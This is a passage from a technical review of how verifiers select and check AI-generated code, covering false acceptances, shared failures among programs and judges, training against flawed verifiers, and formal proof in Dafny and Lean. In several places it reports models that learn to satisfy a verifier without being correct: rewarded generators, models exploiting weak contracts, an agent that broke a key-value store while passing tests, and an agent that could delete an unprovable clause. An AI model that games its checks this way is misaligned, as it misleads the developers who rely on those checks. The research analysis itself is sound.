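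SPLIT was better at ranking plans than at predicting exact success rates. With simulated verifiers, its forecasts for up to 8,192 candidates were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a curve that assumed steady growth. For top-score selection on SWE-bench, the steady-growth curve was more accurate, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3 for SPLIT.

False acceptances also reduce the benefit of favouring the tasks most likely to be solvable. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) compared taking turns among unsolved tasks with using a related model's past results to decide which tasks to favour. On CodeContests, with an average of 16 attempts per task and a perfect verifier, the second method solved 3.3 percentage points more tasks. A false acceptance rate of 2% cut this gain to 1.9 points, and a rate of 5% cut it to 0.3. A false rejection rate of 20% hardly changed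 the gain.

A task leaves the queue once the verifier accepts a program for it. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong programs (f = 0.05), a task that the model can never solve has a 56% chance of leaving within 16 attempts. Taking turns among tasks then wastes less effort on unsolvable ones, but only because the system wrongly counts them as solved. In Bae's calculations, the remaining gain from taking turns depends almost entirely on f multiplied by the number of attempts per task.

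### When more candidates do help

The same product, n × f, gives the best argument for drawing more candidates. A wrong program can displace a correct one only if the verifier accepts at least one wrong program, and the chance of that is at most n × f. Iyengar proves from this that

0 ≤ (1 − (1 − tp)^n) − S_n ≤ n × f

The expression in brackets is the success rate with the same t but no false acceptances. With f = 0.001 and 20 candidates, false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most two percentage points. On the task with p = 0.01 and t = 0.9, they lower it by less than 0.2 points. Even with 100 candidates, the success rate is 57%, compared with 59.5% for a verifier that never accepts a wrong program. As long as n × f stays small, a ceiling far below 100% has little practical effect, because the system stops drawing long before its success rate reaches that ceiling.

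Good tests can be accurate enough for this. CodeContests problems come with public example tests, and Iyengar found that these accepted no wrong programs for most problems, but many for a few. Using these tests, SPLIT's plans solved 2.9% of problems with a budget of 4 units per problem and 15.3% with a budget of 256. The number of units each sample used depended on the size of the model. The solve rate was still rising at the largest budget.

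*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) shows how much the choice of verifier matters even with a small pool of candidates. Hu used a Qwen model to generate five programs for each LiveCodeBench task. The first program was correct on 72.3% of tasks, and at least one of the five was correct on 84.1%.

| Selection rule | Correct (%) | Wrong first choices fixed | Correct first choices lost |
|---|---|---|---|
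| Public tests | 80.5 | 235 | 0 |
| Model from the same family | 75.8 | 199 | 98 |
| Tests that a model wrote | 75.0 | 80 | 2 |

The model fixed almost as many failures as the public tests did, but it also replaced 98 correct programs with wrong ones. The model-written tests did little harm but missed most of the available gain.

For current model-based verifiers, the bound gives a stronger guarantee for small pools than for large ones. The newer models in Farrag's replication accepted about 1% of buggy programs. At that rate, false acceptances can cause a loss of at most 5 points with five candidates, but with 100 candidates the bound is 100 points, so it rules out no loss. The actual loss depends on the solve rate, p. With t = 0.95, the ceiling would still be about 98% for a task with p = 0.3, but 49% for one with p = 0.01.

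## What happens when the verifier shares the generator's mistakes?

A verifier's average false acceptance rate can be misleading if the verifier tends to miss the mistakes the generator tends to make. Engineers ran into this problem long before language models, when they tried to make software safer by having several people write the same program.

### Programs that fail together

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority's output. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a thousand. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

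Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

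The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 127 such tests. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. These two failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two expected by chance (2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000).

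The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also warned that they had studied only one application, and that their result showed N-version programming to be less reliable than the theory predicted, not useless. Some of the method's proponents criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work.

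In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents ran models from several companies and wrote in Python, Rust or Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, 27 of these programs never failed. Two or more of the others failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common fault concerned whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form an obtuse triangle.

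Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program that accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Almost a third of the possible trios still failed on some inputs, because a majority vote cannot correct a fault that two of the three programs share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting among generated programs. They used 224 competition problems and twelve models, most of them small or old by late 2026. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved 27% with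 three programs and 24% with five. Failures overlapped most on boundary inputs, where a check is most useful. Asking the models for unconventional solutions barely changed this overlap.

### What overlap does to the false acceptance rate

The same arithmetic applies when the second program is a verifier. Let c be the share of the generator's wrong programs that contain a mistake the verifier shares, and let f₀ be the verifier's false acceptance rate on the rest. If the verifier accepts every shared mistake, its overall false acceptance rate is

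f = c + (1 − c) × f₀

With f₀ = 0.02 and c = 0.2, the false-acceptance rate f is about 0.22. For a task with a solve rate of 0.3 and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct programs, this lowers the success formula's precision ceiling from 95% to 64%. A developer who tested the verifier on bugs from another source might measure a false-acceptance rate of only 2%.

### One false sentence in the task

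*Verification Trap* deliberately creates a shared mistake by adding one false sentence to programming tasks and leaving the hidden tests unchanged. For HumanEval+ and MBPP, the sentence guarantees that the input is sorted in ascending order. For LiveCodeBench, it guarantees that no input is larger than 100. A control version of each task has a harmless extra sentence instead.

A model wrote 64 candidates for each task. A verifier that had read the same task description then wrote tests. The system returned the candidate that passed the largest share of them, taking the earliest in a tie. The study covered five models, all small or old by the standards of late 2026, in 11 combinations of model and benchmark.

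The false sentence lowered the share of tasks for which the returned program was correct in all 11 combinations. The drop ranged from 4.4 to 13.8 percentage points and averaged 8.4. The table gives the HumanEval+ results in percent.

| Model | Returned program correct, original task | Returned program correct, false sentence | Coverage, original task | Coverage, false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
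| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.1 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 85.2 | 75.2 | 93.3 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85.8 | 72.0 | 90.5 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.9 | 63.9 | 94.3 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.7 | 73.3 | 95.3 | 86.7 |

The false sentence also left more tasks without any correct candidate. Across all 11 combinations, this fall in coverage explains about half of the 8.4-point loss. The rest comes from a wider selection gap, meaning that the system more often returned a wrong program even though a correct one was available. On MBPP, the largest Qwen model had the same coverage with and without the false sentence, so its whole 6-point loss came from selection.

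Selection got worse because the verifier wrote fewer tests that could expose the mistake. An unsorted list can expose a program that relies on sorted input. On HumanEval+, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used an unsorted list in 41% of its list tests for the original tasks, but in only 22% after reading the false sentence. The harmless sentence barely changed the figure. Writing more tests did not solve the problem. When the 7-billion-parameter model's verifier wrote 30 tests per task instead of 5, the rate of avoidable wrong choices stayed the same on HumanEval+ and fell by 2.6 points on MBPP.

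To separate the verifier's part from the generator's, the researchers kept the candidates generated with the false sentence in the prompt and removed the sentence only from the verifier's prompt. Avoidable wrong choices fell by 2.9 points with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, 7.9 points with the 32-billion-parameter one and 4.3 points with GPT-4o-mini.

Whether the returned programs were wrong depends on which task description they are judged against. A program that relies on sorted input satisfies the altered description but fails the hidden tests, which follow the original. The experiment therefore resembles a situation in which a user unknowingly gives a model false information about their data. It does not measure how often users do this, or how often a model adopts a false assumption that the prompt doesn't state.

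### The largest-element task with a false hint

Suppose the largest-element task also specifies that every number in the list is positive. Starting the running maximum at 0 is then a valid shortcut. Say that 48 of 64 candidates use it, and the other 16 start from the first element.

A verifier that relies on the hint might write ten tests, such as [5, 3, 7] and [2, 9, 4], all with positive numbers. All 64 candidates pass all ten, so the system returns the first one, which is correct on lists of negative numbers only a quarter of the time, even though coverage is 100%. A hundred more tests with only positive numbers would not change this result. One test on [-3, -1], written by someone who had not read the hint, would eliminate all 48 faulty programs.

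A formal verifier would not catch the error if its contract included the hint that every number is positive as a precondition. The faulty program returns the larger of 0 and the true maximum, which is always the true maximum when every number is positive, so the program meets that contract.

### Evidence that does not depend on the false sentence

*Verification Trap* also tried to recover the correct programs that the system had passed over. A simple statistical model first flagged the tasks where selection had probably gone wrong, using only the verifier's tests and their results. It did this fairly well, with an AUC of 0.85. A language model then wrote extra candidates for the flagged tasks, with instructions not to rely on convenient assumptions about the input.

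The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HumanEval+, where the system had returned a correct program on 77.0% of tasks and coverage was 89.9%.

| How the system chose from the enlarged pool | Change in correct programs returned (points) |
|---|---|
| Original verifier's tests | +0.7 |
| Prefer an extra candidate if its test score is close to the best | +4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini reads each program for unjustified assumptions | +4.7 |
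| The same, reading from several perspectives | +5.4 |

The original verifier gained little from the better candidates because its tests still could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. The best alternative recovered 42% of the selection gap. Gains were smaller on MBPP (about 3 points) and LiveCodeBench (0 to 1.4 points).

These methods had some help that a developer would lack. The prompt named sorted input as an assumption to avoid, and the extra candidates came from the task description without the false sentence. A developer who believes that sentence would have no reason to remove it. When GPT-4o-mini read the programs with the false sentence still in its prompt, the gain was 3.4 points, compared with 4.1 without it in the same experiment. Looking for unjustified assumptions therefore seems useful in itself, although the extra candidates were still in the pool.

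### When more judges make things worse

A common remedy for unreliable verdicts is to take a majority vote among several judges. This works if their mistakes are independent. If most of the judges accept the same wrong program, it is more likely to pass a vote than a check by one of them.

Iyengar works out when a vote helps. Suppose each vote on a particular candidate has probability q of being "accept". A majority of k votes, with k odd, then accepts the candidate with probability

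B_k(q) = the sum, over every j greater than k/2, of C(k, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(k − j)

If q is above one half, more votes push this probability towards 1, and if q is below one half, they push it towards 0. Let T_k be the average of B_k(q) over correct candidates and F_k the average over wrong ones. Compared with a single vote, k votes lower the precision ceiling exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

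The vote does harm if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances, so a rise in false acceptances alone does not make it harmful.

Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of candidates are correct. Of the wrong candidates, 60% are deceptive, and each judge votes to accept a deceptive candidate with probability 0.75. For the other wrong candidates, that probability is 0.05, so a single judge accepts 47% of wrong candidates overall. The table extends the example to three and nine votes in two cases. In the first, all judges accept the same 90% of correct candidates and reject the other 10%. In the second, each judge accepts each correct candidate with probability 0.6.

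| Votes | Wrong candidates accepted (%) | Ceiling, judges agree on correct candidates (%) | Ceiling, each correct candidate wins 60% of votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0 | 56.1 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 50.9 | 54.1 | 45.9 |
| 9 | 57.1 | 51.3 | 46.1 |
| Unlimited | 60.0 | 50.0 | 52.6 |

In the first case, voting cannot get any more correct candidates accepted, so the extra false acceptances lower the ceiling. In the second, voting eventually accepts every correct candidate, which outweighs the extra false acceptances, but nine votes are far too few to show much benefit. If each vote had instead accepted every wrong candidate with the same probability, 0.47, enough votes would have rejected nearly all of them. One judge's average false acceptance rate cannot distinguish these situations.

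Language models used as judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed eight models' verdicts on answers to competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. Each vote came from a randomly chosen judge. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer as correct. If the judges had made errors independently at the same average rate, this would have happened for only about 15% of the wrong answers.

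Going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. By Iyengar's condition, the vote lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems. Gains on other problems offset the losses, so overall success barely changed, by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

The same eight judges helped on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Using nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of questions, and success improved by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

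Neither benchmark involves code, so the size of these effects may be different for code. In Mahmud's Verilog reviews, repeated votes from one model did not help. A developer can check Iyengar's condition by collecting several verdicts on programs already known to be right or wrong.

### Judging one's own work

A model has *self-preference* if it is more lenient towards its own work than towards equally good work by others. This is harmful when a verifier accepts its own wrong programs more often than comparable wrong programs from another source.

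In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 was more inclined to call a program correct when it had written the program itself. They used problems from AtCoder, a programming-competition site. This is weak evidence of bias, because a model's own programs may also be correct more often. But the model became better at recognising its failures on the hardest problems, where it usually failed.

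The overlap was clearer when models tested their own code. Programs passed tests written by the same model more often than they passed the official tests. The difference was up to 40 percentage points when the model supplied both the inputs and the expected outputs, but at most 5 points when the model supplied random inputs and a correct reference program supplied the outputs. Much of the larger difference therefore probably came from expected outputs that repeated the program's mistake. In the largest-element task, for example, the expected output for [-3, -1] would be 0.

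Pairwise comparisons can hide a model's preference for its own code. In CodeJudgeBench, the same model wrote both programs in each pair, so a judge that was more lenient towards that model's code would have favoured the wrong program as much as the right one.

### Verifiers from another family

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when checking its answers, a different model may be a better judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how well models check their own answers, those of another model in the same family (a series such as Llama 3 or Qwen2.5), and those of a model from a different family. According to Hu, the main result is that cross-family verification becomes more effective as the two models become less alike.

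Choosing a verifier from a different model family does not make up for lower ability. In Hu's experiment, a smaller model from another family returned a correct program on 74.3% of tasks, compared with 75.8% for the same-family selector. The smaller model fixed fewer wrong first choices (175) and replaced more correct ones (118) than the same-family selector. Hu attributes the difference to ability, not family. A fair test of the effect of family would need two verifiers of equal ability.

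Models from different companies also share many mistakes. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs written by the same agent system and 55% of pairs written by different systems. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped most between weak models, while stronger models had more distinctive failures. The choice of second model therefore matters, and it is worth measuring how much its failures overlap with the first model's.

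Changing the model also does not fix mistakes in the task description. In *Verification Trap*, GPT-4o-mini tested programs written by Qwen, a model from a different family, but it still made better choices once the researchers removed the false sentence from its prompt. A developer can vary the instructions as well as the model, or use evidence from outside both, such as real input data. In the *Coding Triangle* experiments, combining tests from several models made them better at rejecting wrong human submissions.

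### Training against an imperfect verifier

Developers also use verifiers to train generators, by rewarding programs that the verifier accepts. This training makes accepted programs more common, whether they are right or wrong. The generator can therefore learn to make mistakes that the verifier misses, even if the two models had little in common at the start.

In a hypothetical example, 30% of a generator's programs are correct, 60% are wrong in ways the verifier always catches, and 10% are wrong in ways it never catches. The verifier also rejects 10% of correct programs at random. It initially accepts 10 of every 70 wrong programs, a false acceptance rate of about 14%. In each round of training, the generator learns to reproduce the mix of programs that the verifier accepted in the previous round.

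| Training rounds | Correct (%) | Wrong programs the verifier accepts (%) | All programs the verifier accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 14.3 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 73.0 | 100 | 92.7 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 100 | 92.9 |
| 10 | 51.1 | 100 | 94.9 |

The first round works well, but it removes every mistake that the verifier can catch. After that, the verifier's approval provides no useful information, and its false rejections gradually make correct programs rarer. The acceptance rate, which the developer sees during training, keeps rising while correctness falls. Real training is less simple because a generator can also learn to solve new problems, but the incentive is the same. The developer would need a check that training does not reward to detect the decline.

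Evidence from actual training on code is weaker than the argument. Shum and colleagues used two verifiers as rewards, and training collapsed with one of them even though both were about equally good at selecting patches. They did not report how many new false acceptances the generator learned to trigger, which would have tested the argument directly.

Iyengar's finding that wrong programs from stronger models pass weak tests more often is consistent with this effect. But it compares different models rather than one model before and after training, so the reason may just be that stronger models make subtler mistakes. The key-value store that stopped storing data is a closer match, although in that case the agent was revising a program and the model itself didn't change.

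## How does a formal verifier check code, and how often can models satisfy one?

A formal verifier breaks the claim that a program meets its contract into smaller logical statements, called *verification conditions* or proof obligations. If all of them are true, the program meets the contract on every input the precondition allows. The verifier accepts the program only when it has a proof of each one.

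Loops cause most of the difficulty. Code without loops has a limited number of paths, so the verifier can check each one. A loop may run any number of times, so the verifier needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and still true after every pass. The verifier usually can't find a good invariant, so the programmer or the model has to write one.

### Proving the largest-element function correct

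Here is a correct version of the function in Dafny, with its contract and invariants:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |a| ==> a[j] <= best
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < |a| && a[j] == best
{
  best := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= best
    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < i && a[j] == best
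  {
    if a[i] > best { best := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, and the "ensures" lines are the postcondition. |a| is the length of the list, and positions start at 0. The variable i is the number of elements the program has examined. Together, the invariants mean that best is the largest of the first i elements. For the list [5, 3, 7], best is 5 when i is 1, still 5 when i is 2, and 7 when i is 3.

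Write n for the length of the list, Inv(i, best) for the three invariants together, and Q for the postcondition. The loop gives three obligations:

Entry: if n > 0, then Inv(1, a[0])

Step: if Inv(i, best) and i < n, then Inv(i + 1, best′), where best′ is the larger of best and a[i]

Exit: if Inv(i, best) and i ≥ n, then Q

On entry to the loop, only position 0 counts as examined. Since best equals a[0], it is one of the examined elements and none of them exceeds it. The remaining invariant becomes 1 ≤ 1 ≤ n, which follows from the precondition.

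**Step.** If a[i] is greater than best, best becomes a[i]. Every earlier element was at most the old best, so it is less than a[i], and position i holds the new best. If a[i] is not greater than best, best stays the same, a[i] doesn't exceed it, and the position that held it still does. In both cases, i + 1 is at most n because i was less than n.

When the loop exits, i ≥ n. The invariant gives i ≤ n, so i = n. The first i elements are then the whole list, so the last two invariants are exactly the postcondition.

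This is proof by induction on the number of passes, so it covers lists of any length the precondition allows. Dafny also checks that each list access is within bounds, which for a[0] relies on the precondition, and that the loop ends. The loop ends because the number of elements left, n − i, falls by one on every pass and can't go below zero.

### Which obligation fails for the faulty program

The faulty program starts with best = 0 and i = 0. Suppose the developer keeps the same invariants but allows i to be 0. The entry obligation then fails, because the membership invariant requires some position below 0 to hold the value 0, and there is no such position.

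That failure doesn't yet show that the program is wrong, because it occurs for every list, including lists such as [5, 3, 7] for which the program gives the right answer. A developer might weaken the invariant to "best is 0 or one of the first i elements". The entry and step obligations then hold, but the exit obligation fails. For the list [-1], the loop ends with i = 1 and best = 0, which satisfies the weaker invariant but violates the postcondition. Because the program returns a wrong answer on that list, no invariant can make all three obligations true.

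Correct code can also fail verification if the proof is incomplete. If the developer leaves the membership invariant out of the correct version, Dafny can't prove the exit obligation. When the loop ends, it can establish only that nothing in the list exceeds best, which for [5, 3, 7] would also be true if best were 8. Much of the work researchers now give language models is supplying such missing lines.

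### Solvers and kernels

Dafny and Verus pass each obligation to an *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. They use it to search for a counterexample. For part of the step obligation, a counterexample would be a list, an i and a best such that the invariants hold, a[i] > best, and some examined element a[j] is greater than a[i]. If j = i, a[i] would have to exceed itself. If j < i, the invariant gives a[j] ≤ best < a[i], a contradiction. The solver reports that no such values exist, which proves this part of the obligation. For the faulty program's exit obligation, counterexamples such as a = [-1] and best = 0 do exist, so the tool rejects the program. It also rejects a program if the solver runs out of time or stops without an answer.

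Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are *proof assistants*. The user or model instead supplies a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. The system expands it into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the rules. For the case above, the proof would cite the invariant and then the rule that a[j] ≤ best and best < a[i] together imply a[j] < a[i]. The kernel doesn't search for anything, so whoever writes the proof has more to do.

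Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, writes that automation makes proofs quicker to write but limits what they can express. Automated proofs can also be fragile. Lean (2026) recounts that Z3, a solver by Leonardo de Moura, helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but that minor edits to a program could break Z3's whole-program proofs. De Moura began the Lean project in 2013 to combine automated and interactive proof.

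Proofs can be several times longer than the code they verify. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Tan reports three to ten lines of proof per line of code in published projects.

### Sampling until the checker accepts

When a formal verifier does the checking, a candidate consists of a program together with its invariants or proof. Suppose that a model writes correct code for some task 60% of the time, and that 5% of its correct programs come with a proof that checks. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 3%. If attempts are independent, at least one of 100 succeeds with probability

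1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

This is the success formula with a false acceptance rate of zero, so its precision ceiling is 100%, where "correct" means meeting the contract. The system can stop at the first program the verifier accepts, because a second would be no more certain to meet the contract.

When programs are checked with tests, each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Tan notes that Goedel-Prover, a model for mathematical proofs, generated up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems. If nearly all of those were wrong, a checker that accepted 1% of wrong candidates would have let through about 256. Sampling on that scale makes sense only if the checker almost never accepts a wrong candidate.

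Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker also helps when an agent repairs code. Repeated revision against tests led to the key-value store that stopped storing data. If an agent instead revises until the proof checks, the final code must meet the contract, although the contract may leave out something the user wanted.

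The agent must also be unable to change the contract. Otherwise it could delete the clause that it can't prove.

### Letting a fallible ranker guide the search

The same reasoning makes it safe to use an unreliable scorer alongside a formal verifier. Suppose only one of 100 candidates has a valid proof. The system needs one verifier run with a perfect ranker, about 50 on average with a random order, and 100 with the worst possible ranker, but it returns the same program in each case. The ranker's mistakes waste computing time, whereas most of the rankers described earlier make the final choice, so their mistakes give users wrong programs. If the system can run the verifier only 20 times, a poor ranker may leave it with nothing to return, but can't make it return a program that violates the contract.

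Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues (2024), in *VerMCTS*, use a verifier during the search as well as at the end. Their method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is an unfinished program. One round works as follows:

1. The system selects a node, balancing those that have done well against those it has rarely tried.
2. The language model extends the node's text, one line at a time in Dafny or one command at a time in Coq, until the verifier can judge the result.
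3. If the verifier rejects the extended text, the system discards it and records a score of −1. If the verifier finds no error so far, the system adds it to the tree with a score of +1.
4. The system passes the score back to the earlier nodes on that branch.

The selection rule picks the node s with the highest value of

p_s × c × √(log N_parent / N_s) + (average score at s)

where N_s is the number of visits to the node, N_parent the number of visits to the node above it, and c controls how much the search explores. Every node also has a "widen" option, with a lower weight p_s, which asks the model for another continuation from the same point. Without it, the search could get stuck if the first few continuations were all bad.

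The search loses nothing by dropping a rejected beginning, because no valid program can start that way. A score of +1 is an optimistic guess, since an accepted beginning may still not lead to a valid program. Brandfonbrener and colleagues considered training a model to estimate a node's value but decided that this would need too much data. Using such a model to guide the search wouldn't weaken the guarantee, because the verifier would still have to accept the finished program.

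The method was tested on 15 problems, nine in Dafny and six in Coq, with a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. Each problem asked for definitions, functions and a proof. With a limit of 5,000 generated tokens, the search's success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of sampling whole programs. In Dafny its success rate was four times as high, and in Coq whole-program sampling never succeeded. Letting the model read the verifier's error messages and try again did worse than whole-program sampling, perhaps because that model was poor at repairing code in unfamiliar languages. Current agents rely heavily on error messages, so this last finding probably doesn't apply to them.

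Each model wrote its own theorem statement, so the researchers added a second theorem that the model never saw, with a proof that cited the model's theorem. This proof failed if the model had proved something other than what the task required.

### How often models supply a proof for given code

The easiest benchmark task gives the model both the program and the contract, so the model only has to supply the proof or its missing hints. DafnyBench, from 2024, has 782 Dafny programs without their assertions and loop invariants. *AutoSpec* (2026) reports that the best model in the original evaluation, Claude 3 Opus, solved 67.8% of the tasks in up to ten attempts. By autumn 2025, models had reached 96% on this kind of task, according to Bursuc and colleagues in *A benchmark for vericoding*. That leaves little room for strong models' scores to differ on DafnyBench.

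*AutoSpec* also introduces a harder benchmark of 159 tasks, on which eight coding agents had up to 100 turns each to build a machine-checked proof. The best, running Claude Opus 5.5, solved 73.0%. All eight did worse on the more complex of the benchmark's two tiers.

A model's success rate depends heavily on how it works on the proof. Verina is a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a contract. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) gave three models that specialise in mathematical proof five independent samples per task, with no chance to react to errors. These models proved between 13.8% and 16.4% of the tasks, and two general-purpose Qwen models proved 2.6%. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for another specialised model, Kimina-Prover, which solved 34 of 183 Verina tasks. In the same comparison, agents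 that combined Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with tools for working in Lean did much better. Unlike a model that writes a whole proof in one go, an agent can look at what remains to be proved, try one tactic at a time, search the library for a useful theorem and recover from a mistake.

A proof can also stop working when the code changes, even if the program's behaviour stays the same. Mandiga and Li rewrote the Verina programs without changing their behaviour, used Lean to confirm this, and then rechecked the old proofs. When the rewriting moved code into a helper function, only 13% to 27% of the specialised models' proofs still worked. Only 4% of the human-written reference proofs did, though they covered simpler tasks and their writers had not meant them to last. Changing a single name repaired 58 of the 85 failed model proofs that were eligible for this fix. Benchmark scores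 don't measure this maintenance, which a developer would face after every edit.

### Code and proof for a given contract

In the next task, the model receives only the contract and must write both the program and the proof. Some researchers call this *vericoding*, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program loosely and accepts what the model writes. Bursuc and colleagues' 2025 benchmark contains more than 12,000 contracts. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Dafny's automation probably explains part of its lead, but the three languages had different sets of problems, so the figures don't measure the effect of the language alone.

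Scores on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 HumanEval problems adapted to Lean, can become outdated quickly. The best result in the early evaluation that *AutoSpec* lists was 8.7%, from Claude 3.7 with ten minutes per task. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, with 16 agents taking up to 32 turns each. The later test used problems translated into imperative code, which updates variables in loops, and the researchers corrected faulty specifications along the way. The stronger model, larger budget and different tasks all contributed to the rise, but their effects can't be separated from these results.

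| Benchmark | What the model receives | Model and budget | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Code and contract | Claude 3 Opus, 10 attempts | 67.8 |
| AutoSpec | Code and contract | Claude Opus 5.5, 100 turns | 73.0 |
| Verina | Code and contract | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 5 samples | 16.4 |
| CLEVER | Contract | Claude 3.7, 600 seconds | 8.7 |
| CLEVER, imperative version | Contract | Claude Opus 4.5, 16 agents × 32 turns | 62.1 |

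Tan's experiments isolate the effect of the search method better because they keep the model fixed. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks in Lean, the model solved 46.2% when it could repair its own failed attempts. Splitting each task into smaller goals, checking them separately and revising the proofs raised this to 69.2%. This method also solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks on Verina. Tan separately trained open models in Dafny, using the verifier's verdicts as the reward, and raised their pass rate on a cleaned-up set of tasks from 9.7% to 31.1%. An earlier run reached 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak contracts.

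Some tasks have no solution. *WybeCoder* let agents either satisfy a Verina contract or prove that no program could, and nearly every model proved 12 of the contracts impossible. No model can score 100% on a benchmark that counts those tasks as failures.

Whole projects are harder to score than single functions. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on building verified Lean repositories and counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification. An agent could prove a large share of the specifications just because many were easy. And when the agent also writes the code, an unproved specification may mean that the code violates it.

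### Everything from prose

In the full task, the model starts from a description in ordinary language and writes the contract, then the program, then whatever else the verifier needs to accept the program. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, built the VeriCodeBench benchmark to test this, with 100 problems each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model never sees a human-written contract, so any misunderstanding of the description carries through to the later steps.

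Qian and colleagues give a program a *code validity* score of 1 if the verifier accepts it against the model's own contract, and 0 otherwise. They also score *specification coverage*, the share of the researchers' required clauses that the model's contract guarantees. An SMT solver checks whether the model's postcondition implies each required one. For preconditions, it checks whether the required precondition implies the model's, so that a model gains nothing by excluding difficult inputs. A task counts as solved only if the program is valid and coverage is complete.

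If a model's contract for the largest-element task leaves out only the membership clause, its coverage is two out of three. The task then counts as failed, even if the verifier accepts the program.

Multiplying or averaging separate scores for contracts and code can't replace this joint measure. A model that writes a complete contract for 60% of tasks and valid code for 60% may succeed at both on anywhere from 20% to 60% of them. Success at one affects success at the other, because a fuller contract gives the model more to prove. In Qian and colleagues' experiments with four models, self-written contracts remained a major obstacle, and more elaborate ones did not reliably lead to more verified programs. Their method, which first lists the separate requirements in the prose and later uses the verifier's errors to guide repairs, improved every measure. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the best results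 with it.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries that people already use (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Earlier projects of this kind needed years of expert work. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026).

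The project avoids having anyone write contracts by starting from existing fuzz tests. Many open-source libraries come with a *fuzz harness*, a small program that passes the bytes generated during fuzzing to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turn the same harness into a theorem, as Lim and colleagues explain:

1. They compile the library and harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. Added checks turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes.
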